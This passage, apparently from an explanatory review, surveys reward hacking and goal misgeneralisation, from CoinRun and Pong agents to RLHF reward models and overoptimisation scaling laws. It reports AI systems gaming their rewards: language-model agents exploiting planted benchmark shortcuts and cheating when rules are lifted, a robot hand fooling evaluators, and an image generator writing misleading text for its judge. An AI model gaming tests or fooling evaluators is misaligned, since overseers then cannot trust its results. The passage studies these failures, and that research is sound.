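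Greater capability can also make an agent less likely to use an exploit, because it has less need of one. For most of the models and games tested, hacking rose as the game got harder, for example when Wordle allowed two guesses instead of six. A stronger model might solve the same puzzle without hacking. On puzzles at the limit of its own ability, though, it might hack as often as a weaker model does on easier ones.

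Instructions also affect the rate of hacking. Forbidding hacks reduced them in all five models that Roth and colleagues tested, though not to zero. The rule in BAITBENCH cut GPT-5.4's rate by 24.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek's rose by 8.3 points, which could be due to chance. In a small preliminary experiment, the same team had agents train a language model to do well on a benchmark. The agents cheated in none of four runs under the original rules, but in four of five when the rules against specific cheats were removed.

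Comparing current models doesn't reveal a clear trend either. Four of them appear in both sets of experiments.

| Model | Rate with planted shortcuts in data | Rate with planted exploits in games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.4% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.0% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.8% | 19.0% |

The percentages in the two columns measure different things, but the order of the four models also changes from one column to the other. Sonnet has the highest rate in one and nearly the lowest in the other.

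Larger models don't consistently hack more or less often than smaller ones from the same company. On the planted data, Claude Opus hacked more often than the smaller Sonnet, while Gemini Pro hacked slightly less often than the smaller Flash. In the games, GPT-5.4 hacked slightly less often than its "mini" version. Across all 12 models in the games, the correlation between the hack rate and the share of games won without hacking is 0.33, calculated from the published averages. Without Gemma 4, the weakest player, the correlation is 0.08.

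Surveys of the field reflect the same uncertainty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, that hacking gets worse as models become more capable, because strong optimisation pushes them towards behaviour that a simplified reward scores wrongly. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cautions that METR's earlier reports of cheating are examples from particular tasks and setups and do not show how common cheating is.

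Companies also train their models differently, and some train against hacking, so a comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of capability. Pan's experiments could, because they used the same algorithm to train every network in a given task. For language models, Çağatan and Zhao come closest to that design, but they tested only four sizes and lacked the resources to finish two of the experiments with the largest model.

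## Experiments with correct rewards and wrongly learned goals

An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward if an easier rule earns the same reward in every training environment. The agent then relies on a feature of its surroundings, as an image classifier does when it learns to recognize the background instead of the animal.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun, in which agents ran past a moved coin to the end of the level, is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level.

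Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always next to a wall at the right end. In the test levels, they placed the coin at random reachable spots. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they went past the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin can still bump into it on the way. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that their agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50 percent. The difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters, so the 59 percent alone doesn't show that the agent had partly learned to seek the coin.

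Langosco and colleagues next trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in a growing share of the training levels. They counted separately how often the agent died or got stuck and how often it reached the end without the coin. Random placement in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced the second kind of failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Shah and colleagues got a similar result by placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, after which their agent went for the coin wherever it was.

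Two percent is still about 2,000 levels in which running to the end no longer reliably gets the coin. The researchers also knew which feature to vary because they had set up the problem themselves.

"Run to the end" is only one description of what the agent learned. Training uses two networks, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward will follow. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was touching the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall passable. The actor went straight through it in all 114 cases, even though the critic's predictions fell once it had passed. The actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to predict high reward at the wall, but neither had learned about the coin.

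### Cheese, gems and keys

The same team built three more environments in which the agent could confuse the rewarded object with something else.

| Rewarded for | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching cheese in a maze | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Reaching a yellow diagonal line | Line placed at random | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
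| Opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The cheese shortcut was harder to remove than the coin shortcut. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

The gem result (from 102 trials) is a failure only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines. In training, the object was always a yellow line, so neither the reward nor the mazes determined whether colour or shape mattered.

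In the game with keys, the goals of collecting keys and opening chests never matched perfectly. The agent got no reward for picking up a key, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one helped it open more chests. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the top of the screen.

### Failures without a moved object

Shah and colleagues extended the idea to any learning system. They count a model as capable of a task if a little more training or a different prompt would get it to do the task well. Their examples show several ways conditions can change.

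In one small grid game, the agent earns a point for each apple it collects and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also collect shields, which destroy monsters. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it for 200 steps. During the test, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields instead of focusing on apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not have this problem. The game itself was the same in the test, and the agent met new conditions only because it played for longer.

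In another game, the agent earns reward for chopping trees, and the trees grow back faster when more are left standing. While the agent was still unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

Language models can do something similar without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues. In each, the computer asks for the values of two unknowns in a sum and then answers. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher still asked "What's 6?" before answering.

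The researchers had designed those three tests to produce the failure. They found a fourth case in an existing agent, which earned reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow the partner. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too, even though it could observe its own negative rewards throughout. It scored far worse than an agent moving at random.

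### Pong agents that watch the other paddle

In the Atari game Pong, two players hit a ball with paddles, and each scores when the other misses. The reward is the score. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent that lists the objects on the screen, computes relations such as distances, and picks its move with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that people can read. The agent moved its paddle according to the height of the opponent's paddle and largely ignored the ball.

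This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with only a small delay. Over 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of its paddle and the ball had a correlation of 99.6 percent. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more dependable cue.

The researchers then made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their agent and ordinary neural-network agents both fell to about the level of random play. In normal Pong, the neural-network agents won by about 16 points on average, and a random agent loses by about 21. Heatmaps of the neural networks had not revealed this weakness, since they highlighted the ball as well as both paddles.

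Hiding the opponent's paddle also produces a screen unlike any the agent has seen, which could itself cause errors. A second test avoids this problem by keeping the opponent visible but freezing it after it returns the ball. The screen looks ordinary, but the paddle no longer shows where the ball is going. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance drops in this case too. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and retrained their agent, it could play with the opponent visible or hidden.

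*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested the problem that Delfosse and colleagues call previously unknown. Its Pong agents learned much faster against an opponent that always tracked the ball than against one that tracked it only half the time. This was a weaker test than hiding the paddle, because an opponent that always tracks the ball could also be easier to beat for other reasons.

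Different Pong agents may use different shortcuts. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) describes one that beat the built-in opponent over 95 percent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up that shot, heatmaps highlighted little besides its own paddle. The paper attributes this to the game being so predictable that the agent hardly needed to look at the ball.

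Blüml and colleagues extended the test to 17 Atari games with 32 variations, most of them meant to make the game easier. In *Freeway*, for instance, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variation stops all the cars. Every type of agent did significantly worse on the variations overall. In a comparison on 15 games, people who had practised for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 and did worse on two. IMPALA, the best of the standard agents, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15, although its average over the full set of variations stayed above expert human level.

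Extra difficulty can't explain most of these drops in performance. But the researchers chose the 15 games partly because most agents did worse on them, so the comparison overstates how often agents fail. A drop also doesn't prove that an agent learned a shortcut, because an agent that has never seen a stationary car may simply respond badly to the unfamiliar picture.

### Learning to drive by imitation

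Designers can avoid writing a reward by training a network to copy an expert. In *behavioural cloning*, the network trains on recordings of the expert and learns to predict each action from what the expert could see, just as a classifier learns to predict labels.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. A network with the dashboard covered has to learn from the road, and drives better. People often retell this as an experiment, but it is a thought experiment.

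A network can score well on recorded driving by relying on the brake light. Suppose, for illustration, that a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes ten times for 20 frames each. If the light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only when braking starts or stops. That makes 20 errors, or 98 percent accuracy, and a test on held-out frames would give about the same figure. When the network drives, however, the light comes on only if the network brakes. Because the light is off at the start, a network that follows this rule never brakes.

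The experiments used simple control tasks and three Atari games. One set of networks also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number on the screen. These networks needed many more demonstrations than the others to do equally well, or never caught up. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when they played.

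De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from Wang and others, who trained networks to drive in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

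The network with history predicted the expert better than the network without it but drove worse on all three driving measures, though collision counts varied widely between runs. A car's past positions show what the driver was just doing, much as the brake light does. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) traces the correlation between the light and braking to a hidden common cause, the hazard that made the driver brake and so turned on the light.

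### Robots that go by the scene

Newer robots often run on *vision-language-action models*, networks that take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models too learn mostly from demonstrations. If every demonstration in one kitchen shows the robot picking up a cup, the network can produce the right movements by recognizing the kitchen, without using the instruction.

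*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes a test of this with a real robot arm. Each of two sets of demonstrations had its own fruit (a banana or a watermelon), camera position and background, and only one set included a yellow tablecloth. In the test, both fruits lay on the table, and the instruction named the one that had never appeared in that scene during the demonstrations. A robot that relies on the scene will reach for the familiar fruit instead of the one named. Each condition had ten trials, enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

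*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) cites studies of such models' inner workings, which found that instructions have little effect on the robot's behaviour when the appearance of the scene already determines it. More data helps only if it adds the right kind of variety. *InfiNoVA* (2026) similarly notes that demonstrations usually cover only a few camera positions, so robots become sensitive to details peculiar to those views.

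### Why checking the reward is not enough

CoinRun's reward function gives 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. A reviewer would be right to approve it, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the goal as correctly specified for the same reason. The problem comes from combining this reward with levels that had the coin at the end, which meant that going to the end earned as much as getting the coin. The reward function does not specify where the coins are.

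In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player is meant to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay at the bottom punching monkeys, because punching earns more points. Anyone could have predicted this by adding up the points, but doing the same for Pong would not have revealed what the Pong agents were doing.

Designers therefore have to ask which other goals would have earned the same reward in the training environments, which is difficult because so much stays constant during training. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book its user's meetings in restaurants, and still does so during the pandemic. Nobody would have thought to include a pandemic among the features to vary in training. Learning the reward from people's preferences instead of writing it by hand does not remove the problem.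 *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes the same kind of confusion in learned rewards.

When conditions change after training, an agent with the wrong goal earns less of a correct reward. Designers who keep measuring the reward during use can notice the drop, though only after the agent has started to fail. They could not have detected the circling boat's failure this way, because its reward was incorrect and it kept scoring well.

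### Is this an ordinary failure to generalise?

Every trained model makes mistakes on unfamiliar data, and Langosco and colleagues class the runner that misses its coin as one type of generalisation failure. They give it a separate name because the agent keeps its skill and loses only the goal, which can do more damage than incompetence. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned the view of the partner-following agent upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing in that game scores about zero, but one that skilfully follows the wrong partner scores far below zero.

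The distinction also affects the choice of remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. Improving the world model usually makes the agent more competent in new conditions, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent will then plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

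To make "keeps its skill" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that the agent takes. Either it was pursuing some goal, or it was a "device" that reacts to what is in front of it by a fixed rule. They count a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

They tested this on artificial paths in a 20-by-20 grid. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths leading efficiently to the goal's old position came from an agent with a goal, compared with 0.0674 for paths that mostly wandered at random. It quickly becomes impractical in larger games, where researchers have to judge by watching.

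By this standard, some of the cases are closer to ordinary failure. The Pong agents could no longer return the ball when the opponent was hidden, so they had lost their skill too. Delfosse and colleagues call this goal misalignment, but it arguably fits Shah's definition poorly. Unlike the CoinRun agents, whose shortcut was for choosing where to go, the Pong agents had learned a shortcut for locating the ball.

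It is also unclear how often agents learn a wrong goal when the experiment isn't designed to produce one. Shah and colleagues say their designed examples reveal little about this. They suggest taking the features that stay fixed during training and measuring what share of them lead the agent to pursue a wrong goal when changed. The Atari variations come closest to such a survey, but they record only drops in score, which could result from either a wrong goal or lost skill.

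## When a person or a trained model gives the reward

The agents that ran past the coin had a correct reward, but when the reward comes from a judge that looks at the agent's behaviour, the reward itself can contain a shortcut. Suppose a drawing program earns a point whenever the small network that told stars from moons by their position labels its drawing a star. The program can exploit the network's shortcut to hack this reward, because any shape drawn at the top right earns the point, whether or not it is a star.

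*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term *reward confusion* for a learned reward that depends on spurious correlations in its training data.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Designers use a judge when they can recognise good behaviour but can't easily write a formula for it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from about 900 human judgements, collected in less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

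The method runs three processes at once. The agent acts and learns by ordinary reinforcement learning. A person watches pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better clip, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A network called a *reward model* learns to predict these choices, and its output is the agent's reward.

If $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips, it predicts that the person will choose clip 1 with probability

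$$\hat P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1}+e^{\hat R_2}}.$$

If the totals are 3 for clip 1 and 1 for clip 2, the predicted probability that the person picks clip 1 is 88 percent. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the person's choice, so it is 0.13 if the person picks clip 1 and 2.13 if the person picks clip 2. In the second case, training changes the network to shrink the gap between the two totals.

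A reward model is trained by supervised learning on clips labeled with people's choices, much as a skin classifier is trained on photographs labeled with diagnoses. It can therefore learn shortcuts for the same reasons. Unlike the classifier, it then supplies the rewards that an agent trains on, often for millions of steps.

Contractors took only three to five seconds to make each comparison. In eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

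### A hand in front of the camera

In one of OpenAI's tasks, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it moved between the camera and the object, which looked much like a grasp on a flat screen.

Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent learned to fool the human evaluator, which it could do without any intention to deceive. Presumably some early clips showed the hand covering the ball, the evaluators preferred those clips, and training made the movement more common. Even a reward model that predicted the evaluators' choices perfectly would have rewarded this behaviour, because the choices themselves were mistaken.

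OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. It didn't change the learning method. A second camera at the side would presumably have worked too. The post doesn't report how often the hand failed before or after the fix.

### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

A reward model can also go wrong when the choices it learns from are sound. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games using recordings of an expert player and up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play. In most runs a program made the comparisons, always choosing the clip with more game points, so the researchers could check the learned reward against the real score. They blacked out the score display so that the network couldn't infer the reward from it.

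They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, stopped updating it and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a model that was still learning, although a finished reward model should make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, it did much worse. The published curves show one run for each of these three games, and in them the predicted reward climbs while the game score collapses.

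The exploits were possible partly because the models mistimed their rewards. Those rewards matched the game's points better when added up over 1,000 steps than over 25. Suppose a model gives its reward as the character approaches a key, rather than when the character takes it. The total is about right for normal play, but an agent can collect the reward repeatedly by walking up to the key and backing away.

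Such tricks didn't last when the reward model kept learning. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, it appeared in the clips, annotators preferred other clips, and it stopped earning reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent hacking only with frozen reward models, although performance sometimes dipped for a while during normal training too. Christiano and colleagues had seen a similar problem when they gathered all their comparisons at the start. Some of their *Pong* agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves.

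### Reward models that pass their test

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for the cues that such models rely on. For each of three simulated robot tasks, they used a known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons. In the table, test accuracy is the share of held-out pairs that the reward model ranked correctly.

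| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the reward model gave the failing policy an average reward of 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The failing agent did very well on the reward it received, so poor learning by the agents can't explain the gap.

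The feeding robot shows how a shortcut turns into a hack. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the patient's mouth, so that $x$ is negative when the spoon is behind the mouth. In simplified form, the true reward was $-|x|$ and the learned reward was $-x$.

| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
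| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

Nearly all the training clips showed the spoon in front of the face, where the two formulas agree, so no test on similar clips could have distinguished them. But the learned reward is highest where they disagree, so training the robot on it moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. A classifier with this kind of shortcut makes errors only if someone happens to give it unusual pictures, whereas the robot's own training produced the unusual cases.

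The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the training clips, and by spinning, the robot reached speeds not seen in those clips. When the researchers removed the inputs that were irrelevant to the true reward, including joint speeds, the robot did much better. The same fix didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which a correct reward also needs.

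A judge may need more information than the agent does. When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the feeding robot's reward model, the robot's success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. The robot still brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. An agent trained on the true reward, which takes spilling into account, succeeded 99.0 percent of the time without any information about the food.

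Choosing the reward model with the highest test score does not reliably prevent bad behaviour. With noisy comparisons, some models that ranked 99.5 percent of validation pairs correctly led to worse behaviour than models that ranked 98.5 percent correctly. A program made all these comparisons, so the experiments don't show how often human choices lead to the same failures.

### Numbers written into pictures

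The reward can also come from a general-purpose model that nobody trained for the task. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) used the vision-language model LLaVA to improve an image generator, Stable Diffusion. LLaVA described each generated picture, and the reward was the similarity between this description and the original request. This often worked. The generator improved on requests like "a dolphin riding a bike", which it had never got right before training.

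When asked for a certain number of animals, the image generator produced one picture of eight turtles under the misspelt words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA can read text in pictures, so if it took the number from the writing, its description would match a request for six turtles. In ordinary photographs, a caption usually agrees with what it describes. Researchers had to add the misleading horse watermark to images themselves, but the image generator could add misleading text during training.

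Black and colleagues give this as an example and leave the wider problem to future work, so the case doesn't show how often generators do this. They also noticed that nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons or artwork. LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily, in which case the judge caused the change. Another possible explanation is that the generator's training pictures of animals playing chess or washing dishes were mostly cartoons.

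A different reward model, which predicts how beautiful people will find a picture, probably did cause a change of style. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings. Most of the top-rated pictures were artworks, and an image generator trained on the model's scores shifted from naturalistic images to artistic drawings. Someone who wanted a beautiful photograph would count this as a failure.

A vision-language model can similarly judge from a camera image whether a robot has succeeded at a task. The model's *false-success rate* is the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Even when this rate is low, many of the rewards can go to failures if the robot rarely succeeds. Suppose that a robot succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, and that the model accepts 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 90 failures. The false-success rate is 10 percent, but half of the 18 rewards go to failures.

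The false-success rate can also rise during training even if the judge doesn't change. If the nine accepted failures all show a hand in front of the object, and the judge accepts 100 percent of failures that look like this, training can lead the robot to put its hand there on most attempts. A low rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate afterwards, so someone has to check the trained robot's accepted attempts by other means, such as a force sensor in the hand.

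Current vision-language models accept wrong answers about images, as the swapped chest X-rays showed, but we can't assume that their error rates on medical questions apply to robots.

### How the true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimise a language model's answers to written requests against a reward model before the answers get worse. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices, and then optimised answers against the smaller models.

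To measure how far a policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_0$, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

For each answer $y$, the fraction is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The divergence is the average logarithm of that fraction over the new policy's answers, and it is zero if the two policies are the same. The distance $d$ is the square root of the divergence.

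They tested two ways of optimising. In *best-of-n* sampling, the starting policy writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. The other way was reinforcement learning. These formulas fitted the true reward $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. The second formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

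For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With 1,000 answers it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so $d$ is 2.43. Taking invented constants $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the true reward is

$$2.43\times(1-0.25\times2.43)\approx0.95.$$

The starting policy's average is zero on this scale. The same calculation for other values of $n$ gives the whole curve.

| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | True reward |
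|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Beyond it, every extra answer makes the expected result worse, although the reward model's own score keeps rising.

Picking the best of many answers should produce this rise. If answer quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above average when $n$ is large. The divergence also grows roughly as $\log n$, so the gain is approximately linear in $d$.

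An imperfect reward model makes that line less steep, because some of the selection favours answers that the model overrates by chance. If its score is the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normal with mean zero, then an answer with score $s$ has an expected true reward of

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}\;s.$$

With equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. But the true reward still rises whenever the score does, so this kind of noise can't explain the fall.

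Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score length itself, and optimising against it will then produce answers far longer than anyone wants. This is the same kind of error as the feeding robot's, and one of the situations that Goodhart's law describes.

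The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the true reward fell less. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The size of the policy mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, with almost the same gap between predicted and true reward. In Pan's traffic and COVID-19 simulations, by contrast, larger networks often scored lower on the true reward. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, however. Gao and colleagues also warn that a system able to manipulate its reward model on purpose might not follow their formulas.

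The large model that stands in for human judgement also makes mistakes. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", it gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and a rambling answer about potholes 0.55, so the experiment counted choosing the pothole answer over the sponge as an improvement. The smaller model also scored the pothole answer higher, at 0.95 against 0.23.

### What later results add to the law

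Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's choices between answers used in place of the true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the divergence. But a quadratic curve in $d$, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-$n$, fit about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The result confirms the rise and fall but gives little reason to prefer either of these last two formulas.

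Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest divergence allowed, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}.$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the possible gain. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$ from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the possible gain by only about 41 percent. Allowing the policy to move further than the data supports does not raise this limit and risks overoptimisation.

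The proof treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution, and its upper limit holds for any way of using the comparisons. Gao's curves turn down where the limit levels off, because a badly trained reward model can do worse than the limit. Aouad and colleagues also tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The rule accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the results.

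In all three studies, a model supplied the "true" reward. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment leaves out the gap between what evaluators choose and what they want, and they cite the grasping hand as an example of this gap.

### What a human judge can see

A person who watched the boat circle in its lagoon would know that it wasn't racing. People can also give more helpful rewards than a game does. Christiano and colleagues found that evaluators favoured any progress towards passing another car in the driving game *Enduro*. The agent trained on their choices did better than one trained by a similar method on the game's score. The second agent rarely passed a car by chance, so it had little to learn from.

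But the person has to see enough of the behaviour. In a two-second clip, a boat turning in the lagoon and knocking over a target might look better than one sailing along an empty stretch of the course. The circling is obvious only in a longer clip. DeepMind (2017) estimates that a person has to review only about 0.1 percent of an agent's behaviour. That makes the method practical, but a rare failure may never appear in the clips.

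People can also reward the wrong behaviour even when they see it clearly. The evaluators whom Ibarz and colleagues hired for *Pong* and *Breakout* cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from letting the ball past, because play restarted with an easy hit. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they marked the agent down for dying, which the game does not penalise, and the agent became passive. The evaluators also made plain mistakes in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons.

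Some parts of a task don't appear on camera. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large motor forces that their robot tasks normally include, because an evaluator can't see those forces in a video. A robot that strains its motors may move exactly like one that doesn't, so the evaluator would have no reason to choose between them. Similarly, the white lines help a person judge where the hand is, but not how firmly it holds the ball.

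## What the mathematics says the cases share

A theorem can cover every game or network that meets its conditions, whereas drawing white lines behind a simulated robot hand fixes one failure in one scene. Theorems are therefore one way to investigate whether the boat, the hand and the skin classifier failed for related reasons.

### Extra reward that cancels around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

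$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)]+\gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)]+\gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)]+\dots$$

The $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$ in the second cancels against the third, and so on. Mathematicians say that such a sum *telescopes*. Only the two ends remain:

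$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^tF(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The last term is the same for every policy that starts in $s_0$. The other term disappears if the final state has a potential of zero, or if the episode never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies does not change. Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that nearly optimal policies therefore stay nearly optimal.

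The slides reduce Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle to a row of states. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. Without discounting, one step forward and one step back give these totals:

| Extra reward | Step forward | Step back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 points for moving forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Potential that rises by 3 per state | +2 | −4 | −2 |

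An agent that rides the bicycle back and forth for long enough earns more reward under the second rule than one that rides to the goal. Under the third rule, shaping doesn't change the total reward for riding back and forth.

In the invented boat race, finishing earned 250 points and each loop earned 30. Suppose the designer had meant the 250 as the real reward and added the 30 as shaping. By the end of a loop, the targets have reappeared and the boat is back where it started, so the state and its potential are unchanged. To fit the formula, the designer would have to take back the 30 points when the targets reappear, and a loop would then earn nothing. By the same rule, the StarCraft agents would lose points when shields grow back.

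If a time limit ends the race while the targets are down, the boat keeps its last 30 points because the final potential isn't zero. A potential that changes with time and drops to zero at the deadline can fix this. The online text *Reward Shaping* gives the formula for this case, $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}(s')-\Phi_t(s)$, and the sum telescopes as before.

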